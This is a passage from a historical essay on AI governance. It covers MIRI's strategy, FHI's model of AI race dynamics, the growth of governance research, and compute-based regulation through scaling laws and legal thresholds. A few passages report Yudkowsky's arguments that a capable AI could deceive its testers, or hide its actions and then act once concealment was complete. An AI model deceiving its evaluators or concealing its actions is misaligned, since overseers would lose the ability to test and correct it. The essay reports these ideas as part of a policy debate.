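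MIRI was short of people. It said that funding somewhat limited its hiring, and it thought very few people could do good strategic research on AI. This explains why it had no lobbyists, but not why it did so little of the work that took less time. One of its researchers, Carl Shulman, was due to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy. Muehlhauser found that interviewing an expert took only a few hours of staff time, and MIRI published 16 such interviews in the second half of the year. The experts included computer scientists, a physicist and two economists, but no politician or regulator. A few interviews with politicians or regulators would have tested MIRI's assumptions about policy-makers more directly than a book about the financial crisis.

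More money was also potentially available than MIRI's own budget suggests. In January, Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky how much money he would need to control before he funded work on risks such as AI. Karnofsky answered that it was less than the foundation Good Ventures already had. He was still investigating which problems were neglected, and would later direct large grants to AI governance. MIRI's pessimism about politicians did not permanently rule out political work either. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* records that the organization eventually sought international cooperation to halt AI.

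In the same conversation, Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky whether their different expectations of how AI would develop explained their whole disagreement. Karnofsky thought they might. But in October the critics had expected more chances to test AI before it became dangerous, and had thought people would rally behind safety fairly easily. They still advised MIRI to persuade researchers, not legislators. Neither the small-team scenario nor a low opinion of politicians can explain that advice. A likelier reason is that in 2013 there was at least some AI for researchers to discuss but still almost nothing for legislators to regulate.

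## How AI governance became a research field, 2014 to 2018

In October 2013, the month in which Karnofsky and others questioned MIRI's strategy, FHI published a short report, *Racing to the Precipice*, about several teams racing to build the first AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how careful each team would choose to be if carelessness helped it win, rather than how a careful team could win. No team can solve that problem alone, however good its engineers are. Over the next five years FHI gained a centre for AI policy, a governance programme and a research agenda, and the people who led this work treated such races as one of the main dangers.

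### A race between several teams

In the model, each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A team can therefore win by being more capable than its rivals or by taking fewer precautions. Capability usually decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

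The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

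The answer depends on what the teams know. For two teams, the formulas in the report give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, if neither team knows how capable it is, a team that gives up one percentage point of safety raises its chance of winning by about half a point. But it already had an even chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut its precautions. If µ is 1, giving up the same amount of safety raises the chance of winning by a full point, and both teams cut their safety to 50 per cent.

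A close race is much more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and both teams know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. The rival would then have almost a 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, worth nearly 0.4 to it, whereas letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4. To win, the rival would now have to go below 0.2, which would be worth less to it than the 0.2 it gets by losing, so it gives up. The leader wins with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, it could have chosen complete safety and still won.

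Teams are never worse off knowing nothing, but knowing how strong their rivals are as well as themselves can be safer than knowing only their own strength. In the bottom row, this lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. A team that knows only that it is weak takes risks in every race, but one that can also see its rival takes them only when the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing about where they stood, because nobody knew how hard AI was. If they were right, the danger would grow as the field matured and teams found out.

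Extra competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the top row rise to 60, 67 and 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore wanted groups to merge. They also suggested building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, and favouring approaches to AI in which a team gains very little by being careless. Teams that trusted one another could agree to take more care than they would at equilibrium. In 2006, by contrast, Yudkowsky had advised making sure that one careful group finished first.

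Yet the model leaves out the problem that worried Yudkowsky most, which was that people might not know how to build a safe AI. It assumes that a team that chooses complete safety is certain to succeed, so every disaster comes from competition. The zeros in the table therefore mean only that no team has a reason to cut corners.

The teams also choose their precautions only once. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that a laboratory might become much more careful once its leaders thought their work could end in catastrophe. That would weaken the finding that a team's knowledge of its own progress adds to the danger. Another reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A third concluded from the advice about mergers that people should hope for a monopoly on AI. That follows if disaster is the only thing to avoid, but the model leaves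 out what a monopolist might do with a working AI.

The finding about information complicates AI regulation, because inspections and reporting rules show companies how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh that supports this warning, in which two firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide their capabilities. The two results can both be true, because information about rivals tempts companies to take more risks when they have no agreement but helps them check compliance when they have one.

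Researchers have also put people into simplified races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied the size of the risk and tested whether players responded to it, to their own willingness to take risks, or to their position in the race. Falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. Players have far less to lose than a company or a state, but the result suggests that the competitive pressure described in mathematical models also affects real people.

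Armstrong and colleagues still assumed, as in the small-team scenario, that the first AI would be extremely powerful and that only the winner's precautions would matter. But they dropped the assumption that the outcome was up to a single team, and that change alone made safety a political problem.

### From *Superintelligence* to Puerto Rico

FHI had little money for such work in its early years. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they sometimes had to study less relevant subjects, such as the ethics of human enhancement, to pay the bills. AI became FHI's main subject after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. Even then, the people FHI hired to work on AI in 2011 and 2012, Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, were technical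 safety researchers.

The chapter became *Superintelligence*. *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to a national research assessment, reports that the book sold more than 250,000 copies, came out in 31 languages, and was endorsed by Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The university wrote the case study to show its own influence, so its claims about the book's effects deserve some caution. But Sandberg also dates a large increase in FHI's funding to the book's success.

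In January 2015, many of the people discussed in this report met leading AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a new Boston nonprofit whose president was the physicist Max Tegmark, hosted it. The institute's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included the three founders of Google's AI company DeepMind, Google's director of research and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. Horvitz and another committee member, Bart Selman, had led the 2009 AAAI panel that was very sceptical about AGI risk. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Hibbard all attended. The organisers invited no journalists and barred attendees from sharing each other's remarks without permission.

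Law was one of the four themes, but the session on it mostly concerned products that already existed or soon would. Speakers discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system goes wrong. The organisers wrote that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, carmakers would face 16,000 lawsuits rather than be thanked for the lives saved. The programme also mentioned military and financial systems. Bostrom and Musk were among the speakers at a separate session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. The programme did not list Hibbard's old question of whether governments should control who builds the most powerful AI.

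An open letter followed, with a list of research priorities. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence* reports that the list covered technical, legal and economic problems. DeepMind's founders signed the letter, as did research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk then promised $10 million for research. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015), most of the money was for technical work and the rest was for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

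### The first grants for AI policy

On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 of the nearly 300 teams that had applied. The biggest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. Cecilia Tilli, an FHI researcher, said in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the growing interest was letting policy analysts "engage in the field for the first time".

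*AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the proposal for the centre. The applicants wrote that with earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, "policy has often followed implementation", and that safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put into practice. They therefore wanted to design and test rules before anyone could build superintelligence. Yudkowsky had earlier seen the same worry as a reason to rely on the people building it.

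The centre took the name Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. Kumar dates it to 2015 and Sandberg to 2016. Its early work covered both governance and AI safety. Bostrom wrote about openness in AI research, and the philosopher Toby Ord compared AI with the atomic bomb. Ord also presented a paper on arms races, suggesting that rational competitors might have strong incentives to avoid a race to the precipice. Researchers held a workshop on international governance and surveillance, and another mainly about how to control AI. The centre also listed among its publications a technical paper on how to interrupt an AI safely.

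The centre was an exception among the grants. Only six of the 37 projects concerned policy or strategy, according to Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. After a brief review, its staff thought they would probably not have funded those six projects directly, though they had little confidence in this judgement. The update also mentions two of the three people who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013. Amodei sat on the panel that chose the projects, and a grant supported a workshop that Steinhardt ran at a machine-learning conference. They had advised MIRI to win over AI researchers, and most of the grant money served roughly that purpose.

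Bostrom spoke about AI and international security at the United Nations on 7 October 2015, during the 70th General Assembly. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians, and Bostrom's invitation does not show that they understood it. The recommendations of two British parliamentary committees are better evidence that some politicians were listening. After Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI testified in March 2016, the House of Commons science committee recommended a standing commission on AI that would, among other things, advise on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee in October 2017, and it then recommended that applicants for AI research grants should have to show that they know how others might misuse their work.

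### Open Philanthropy's bet

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority in 2016 and place a larger "bet" on it than on its other causes. He judged that it met all three of his criteria by being highly important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. According to the Oxford case study, he counted *Superintelligence* among the things that had changed his mind about AI.

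In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) focused on "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition refers only to AI's effects, so it covers both a single machine that takes over in an afternoon and many companies' products changing the economy over twenty years. A funder who uses it doesn't have to take a side in the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson before paying for policy research.

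From 2005 to 2016, FHI received a little over £4 million in all, mostly from the Oxford Martin School, which the technology writer James Martin had endowed. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was for the whole institute, not just for governance, and much of it remained unspent because the university later froze hiring. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

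Governance still came second for many donors and researchers. Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, used the term "strategic risks" for dangers that could arise from how powerful governments and companies react to the prospect of advanced AI. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, Dewey said that effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, had historically emphasised these risks less.

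### Dafoe's programme and its agenda

In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who had studied the causes of war, set up FHI's Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which eventually became the institute's largest team. GovAI reported that by the end of 2019 it had seven core researchers and sixteen affiliates and collaborators, and that more than 250 people had applied for a fellowship that accepted five. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent organisation.

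Dafoe drafted a research agenda in July 2017 and released the first full version in August 2018. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) defined the problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" that best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. Safety researchers study how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions in which people build and use it. Dafoe wanted the people building AI to have good incentives and enough time, among other things.

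Dafoe gave time a central place because of a conjecture he found plausible and explained in a 2017 talk. If developers have long enough to test a finished system before they release it, making it safe might not be very hard, but without that time it might be almost impossible. On this view, preventing a race is part of safety work. Yudkowsky would have objected that a system clever enough to need the tests could also deceive the testers. But even someone who agrees with him should want developers to have more time, because they would need it to start again.

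Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophe:

- Governments could use AI for surveillance and persuasion and establish a totalitarian state that nobody could overthrow.
- AI could cause a war between great powers, for example by tempting one of them to strike before a rival gained a lead.
- People could build superhuman AI whose goals conflict with human values, and would be likelier to do so in a race.
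- Competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value in order to stay powerful.

Only one of these dangers is the accident that MIRI was trying to prevent. A perfectly obedient AI could cause the other three, so someone who took this list seriously could not treat governance as a substitute for technical work that might or might not succeed. Hibbard had made a similar argument in 2003, when he worried about AI that served its owners too well.

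Dafoe divided the research into three parts. The first, the "technical landscape", covered how quickly AI might advance, what it could do and how hard it would be to make safe. The second, "AI politics", covered how companies, governments and the public compete or cooperate. The third, "ideal governance", covered what arrangements people should want if they could choose. Members of the group also studied China's AI plans and American public opinion.

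To show why the work was urgent, Dafoe imagined a leading laboratory that expects to gain superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion and strategy after a big push lasting six to 24 months. As in the small-team scenario, one group is about to change the world. But this laboratory knows what is coming and has months to consult governments or negotiate with rivals, whereas the same interval lasted five hours in Yudkowsky's 1999 timeline. Dafoe asked what advice the laboratory should get and what agreements should already exist.

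Dafoe also wrote that the right institutions were plausibly "close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks. That seems too strong, because good institutions can delay a dangerous AI or pay for research, but they cannot make an unsolved technical problem solvable. His claim is more reasonable if the right institutions would hold everyone back until the research was done. But he thought stopping AI progress was "politically infeasible", and he did not want to give up benefits such as cures for diseases.

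### Openness and superintelligence policy

Bostrom's paper on openness appeared in draft in April 2016 and in a journal in 2017. Sandberg describes its subject as a choice between two dangers. If researchers publish their methods, more people can contribute and no single group gets too far ahead, but dangerous abilities may also spread. The race model shows why the choice is difficult. Publication narrows the lead, and in the example above a team with a lead of 0.5 could be completely safe, while one with a lead of 0.2 had a 60 per cent chance of disaster. But a team that expects its rival to share everything has less reason to fear losing, so sharing may reduce enmity. Hanson had made a similar case for sharing in 2008.

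Some members of Dafoe's group later worked on enmity more directly. They proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company promises to give away a substantial part of its profits if they become enormous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) used the race model to study the idea. A company that expects a share of the winner's gains should be less willing to risk a disaster to win, if it believes the winner will pay.

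In 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn began a paper about what good policy would look like if superintelligence were on its way. To avoid depending on one political ideology, the resulting paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), asks how the prospect of superintelligence should change anybody's existing views. For example, people disagree about how much governments should care about economic equality, but if machines could do almost all work, they might all have reason to give it more importance than they do now, or to think about it differently. The paper compares this approach to a vector field, a map that shows a direction of movement from every starting point.

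They sorted the changes under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency includes avoiding disasters and races, but also getting the benefits soon enough for people alive now to enjoy them. Somebody who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may want it quickly, even at some extra risk. This reason for haste, like Yudkowsky's old fear of a nanotechnology war, is unrelated to disliking governments.

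Bostrom and colleagues recommended improving existing systems of global cooperation. Alternatively, they suggested favouring development paths that give an actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. The old idea of a single winner had therefore survived in governance research. The two recommendations also conflict, because states are unlikely to cooperate on a technology they expect to give one of them power over the rest.

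None of this was a programme that a legislature could adopt. According to the paper, concrete policies would need further work. Around 2018 Jade Leung, a researcher in Dafoe's group, said that the group did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". Hibbard's draft regulation of 2003 had been more specific, but he had worked mostly alone, while the new researchers could check one another's ideas and train successors.

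### Why the field grew when it did

Sandberg writes that governance questions became more pressing in the 2010s as deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, made the shape of AI progress clearer. The dates only partly support this. Bostrom started his book in 2009, and FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011, before most of deep learning's famous successes. DeepMind's program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after the policy centre had its grant. Deep learning probably did more to win the subject an audience than to start the work. When Dafoe spoke to effective altruists in 2017, he began his account of AI with image recognition, Atari games and Go.

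Company investment is a more likely reason for the change in what people studied. Kumar (2015) opened *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* by mentioning "rapid industry investment". Two years later Dafoe counted five or six AI companies among the world's ten most valuable firms and warned of races between companies and between countries. In January 2017 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. Companies are also much easier to govern than a lone hacker, because they have shareholders, lawyers and known addresses.

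AI safety research seems to have become respectable before most of the money arrived. Musk said he was giving $10 million because leading AI researchers had said that safety was important. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that the grants in turn made the research look more legitimate. Dafoe's interviewer in 2017 recalled that seven to ten years earlier, "only weirdos" had been willing to discuss the subject. Dafoe found that none of the political science doctoral students who heard his talks thought it was crazy, though he complained that their discipline did not fully support work on the future.

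Money explains how large the field became, but not why anyone chose governance, since Musk's programme, like FHI's first AI appointments, favoured technical work. Dafoe agreed with a remark he heard in 2017 that AI strategy was at the stage AI safety had been at two years earlier, when only a handful of people in the world worked on safety full-time. If small budgets had been the only obstacle, the two subjects should have grown at about the same time.

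Sandberg also gives a reason that did not depend on events, which is that people at FHI came to see that even a complete technical solution might not be enough, because somebody would still have to make developers use it. This is a good argument, but Hibbard had made it by 2006, so it cannot explain the timing by itself. Acting on it seems to have required people with the right training. Dafoe had studied international politics, and Leung was writing a doctoral thesis on it. Flynn had a law degree from Yale and had started at FHI as a volunteer doing the lowest-level office work. The field grew largely by recruiting people like these, while MIRI continued its mathematical work.

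## How reliance on huge computing power made AI look governable

For years, the case against governing AI depended on hardware being cheap. If anyone with a personal computer could do the research, a project could easily stay hidden. From 2018, however, researchers showed that the most advanced AI depended on fast-growing amounts of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations). Training on that scale takes thousands of specialised chips, a large building and as much electricity as a town, so few groups can afford it or hide it.

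Reliance on compute is weaker evidence that governments would have time to respond. If each advance needs ten times as many chips, somebody has to buy them and build data centers for them, which takes months or years. But an AI that found a much better way to use its owners' existing chips could advance without that delay. The need for compute guarantees a warning only if progress comes mainly from adding more of it.

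### Growth in training compute

OpenAI's post *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Growth at the rate of Moore's law, the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase.

The chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image-recognition system to a 2017 Go program. Where possible, OpenAI worked out the number of additions and multiplications from a system's design. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of their rated speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave nearly the same answer, about 5 × 10^17 operations.

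OpenAI aimed for estimates that were correct within a factor of two or three. Even if its compute estimate was three times too low for the first system and three times too high for the last, the doubling time would only rise to about four months. The choice of systems is a bigger problem, because OpenAI plotted well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a broader dataset from the research group Epoch AI, in which compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to March 2023. That is roughly fourfold growth a year, compared with the tenfold growth OpenAI found.

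The source of the growth matters more for governance. The compute that a given sum could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. If training compute doubles every six months for five years, it grows about a thousandfold. If chips become four times better value over the same period, developers have to spend about 250 times as much. Most of the growth therefore came from buying more chips, which a small group could not do. A small group could have kept up on a fixed budget only if better chips had produced all the growth.

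OpenAI wanted governments to fund academic research, which was becoming expensive, and to prepare for much more capable systems, but it did not suggest regulating compute. It also listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the transformer, the 2017 design that later language models use, which took about a twenty-thousandth of the compute of AlphaGo Zero. So Yudkowsky may have been right that a few people could have the crucial idea, but they would have needed a lot of money to find out what it could do.

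Two months before OpenAI's post, Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018). He complained that governments and researchers usually mentioned hardware only as a reason for recent progress. He thought it also determined who controlled the technology. Compared with software and data, he wrote, hardware was "more centralized, more able to be monitored", and governments could influence it through export controls, industrial policy and technical standards.

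Hwang worried about surveillance, unemployment and conflict between the United States and China, so he could recommend controlling AI through hardware without deciding whether AI would take off within hours or over decades. He also doubted that this control would last. New methods might let machines learn from fewer examples, and people who feared losing access to hardware would have more reason to develop them.

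### Whether a powerful AI would come with a warning

Paul Christiano's February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argued against the idea that there would be no time to respond. He predicted that the world economy would double over a full four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas doubling at 3 per cent takes more than twenty years. His "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than anything governments had dealt with before, but they would notice it.

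Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. He thought the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the economy and on military power, so the world would already have changed a great deal when the better one arrived. Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, because chimpanzees have brains quite like ours but almost no technology. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers constantly select for it and should therefore make steadier progress.

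In a discussion published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that a machine can have nearly all the technology of its successor but hardly any of the impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80 per cent slower. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to wait, and one that could hide everything would act. He expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until everybody suddenly died.

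Yudkowsky also doubted that a warning would help. Christiano had imagined a world in which "everyone is already freaking out" before the most powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to covid-19, which alarmed governments but didn't make them scramble to build more vaccine factories. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that frightened politicians will adopt the right policy.

But he also argued in his reply that early AI would not transform the economy, partly because regulators would keep self-driving cars off the roads and hold up new vaccines. If regulators can do that, they have considerable power over AI until it can get around them, and they could use some of that power to regulate training runs.

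Compute makes Christiano's argument more plausible, though the argument does not depend on it. A company that has to spend 250 times as much within five years must either sell weaker systems along the way or persuade investors that it will soon have something to sell, and outsiders will hear about it either way. The economic forecast remains untested, since world output has not yet doubled in four years. Legislators in several places have passed laws on the most advanced AI without waiting for an economic upheaval.

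### Scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) gave companies a reason to keep buying chips. Dario Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013 and was now at OpenAI, was a co-author. The team found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Within wide limits, design details such as the number of layers made little difference.

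The relationship is a power law. If *C* is compute, then

loss = *L* + *aC*^(−α)

where *L* is a floor that more compute cannot remove, *a* is a constant, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. With α at 0.05, close to the value Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, ten times as much compute removes about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor. Halving it takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. If compute doubles every six months, that takes ten years.

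When AI advances through huge computing power rather than an insight by a few people in a basement, progress becomes fairly predictable and extremely expensive, and a government can learn something about the next generation of AI from companies' construction plans. But the scaling law used for these predictions, a formula relating computing power to performance, is only a fit to past experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes it as a local empirical model and warns that the slope can change from one range to another.

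Loss is also a poor guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues note that a model's performance on a particular task can improve suddenly while its loss falls smoothly. Some of these jumps appear because the test marks answers only right or wrong, which hides gradual progress. Knowing this does not help a regulator much if the task is designing a virus, since a small improvement may turn a harmless design into a dangerous one. Officials can tell from a large budget which training run to watch, but not what the finished model will be able to do.

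### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues brought these points together in a February 2024 paper. The 19 researchers included staff of OpenAI and GovAI, the group Dafoe had founded at Oxford. They compared compute with the other inputs developers need and with the finished model on the properties that make something governable.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
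|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can its holder keep others from using it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Can anyone measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI computers are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its owner needs building permits and a connection to the grid. The largest sites are also few. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Somebody might still hide a smaller one underground or inside a factory. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its owner is computing, so officials would also need reports from the owner.

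The owner of a chip can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same computing capacity at once, but neither is true of an algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed, because people can easily copy a published idea. Chips are also easy to count and have measurable speeds, whereas talent has no good unit of measurement.

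The supply chain may matter most. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Competitors cannot quickly replace any of these companies. ASML's machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Hibbard noticed in 2003 that chip factories were rare, and by 2024 they were a much narrower bottleneck.

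Sastry and colleagues compared compute with uranium. Yudkowsky had used the same comparison in 2006 to make the opposite point. He was right that ordinary processors were everywhere, but he did not foresee that the leading developers would need tens of thousands of specialised ones, connected together.

The four properties would let governments see who was building advanced AI, influence who got the means to build it, and enforce rules. The paper considers an international register of chips, reports from cloud providers, limits on how fast chips can communicate, and hardware that runs a large training job only if several parties agree. Its authors disagreed about which of these would be desirable. They warned that officials could leak commercial secrets, that monitoring could threaten privacy, and that whoever controlled the chips might gain too much power. The last danger is serious because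 the bottleneck that lets a government stop a reckless company could also help that government, or a favoured company, dominate everyone else.

They also explained why governments should act before a model is finished. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, and thieves can copy a model but not a data centre. Controlling chips is therefore most effective during training and becomes less effective soon afterwards.

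### Thresholds in law

Governments were already setting the first legal thresholds for computing power when Sastry and colleagues published their paper. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and European negotiators agreed on a lower threshold that December.

| Rule | Total training compute | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
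|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training, security measures and safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft | Duties began in August 2025 and the Act's timetable allows enforcement from August 2026 |
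| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |

None of these figures measures danger. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk", but the developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can apply the same label to models below the threshold. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

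New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three state laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has been slower. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI development. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) found in September that Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and that the three states would let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards.

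The level of the threshold became a separate dispute in November, after Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, called for federal safety legislation. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his concern that small developers would find the rules harder to afford than large developers would. Leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks has a point, but a revenue test like California's removes much of the burden on small developers without raising the threshold for everybody.

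These laws require much less than Hibbard's draft, which would have banned unlicensed private projects above its threshold. The state laws and the EU Act let a company train a model of any size if it does the required testing and reporting. Governments have so far used compute mainly to decide which companies must meet these requirements.

### A rate and a total

Hibbard's limit of 10^15 operations per second was a rate, like a speed limit. The EU's 10^25 operations is a total, like a distance. To compare them, divide the total by the rate:

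10^25 ÷ 10^15 = 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years.

| Amount of training | Operations | Time on a machine at Hibbard's limit |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | 8 minutes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 1.5 × 10^23 | nearly 5 years |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 317 years |
| California threshold | 10^26 | 3,170 years |
| Leading models (2026) | 10^27 | 31,700 years |

Nvidia's B200, a common AI chip in 2026, is rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. The large facility that Hibbard gave as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear ran at 4 × 10^13, though in more precise arithmetic. His law would now cover a single B200, which runs at more than twice his limit, but that chip would need 141 years at full speed to reach the EU threshold.

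A developer that wants to finish training in 90 days, with chips running at a third of their rated speed, needs about 1,700 B200s to perform 10^25 operations and about 170,000 to perform 10^27. At roughly 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of each server, the first cluster draws about 3 megawatts and the second about 310. Satellite images would almost certainly reveal the larger site, but the smaller one could fit inside an ordinary factory. The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is thus a reasonable way to decide which honest developers have extra duties, but catching a dishonest developer just above it would take chip records or an informer.

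A rate is still useful because inspectors can check a machine's speed before anyone switches it on. A total exists only once training is under way, and inspectors have to trust somebody's records of it. Biden's order used both measures. Besides models, it covered any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, a hundred thousand times Hibbard's figure. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

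### Better algorithms

Developers keep learning to do more with the same number of operations. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that the transformer beat a translation system from three years earlier with a sixty-first of the training compute. The compute needed to reach one standard level of image recognition halved every 17 months. Open Philanthropy expressed this as "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If software becomes ten times better, a run of 10^24 operations, which the law does not cover, achieves what used to take 10^25.

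At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours of training, which 2,048 chips could do in under two months. Training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, assuming six operations for each of the 37 billion parameters used on each of 14.8 trillion pieces of text. DeepSeek had to work with chips that Nvidia had adapted to American export controls, so Hwang had been right that trouble getting hardware would encourage people to find ways to need less of it.

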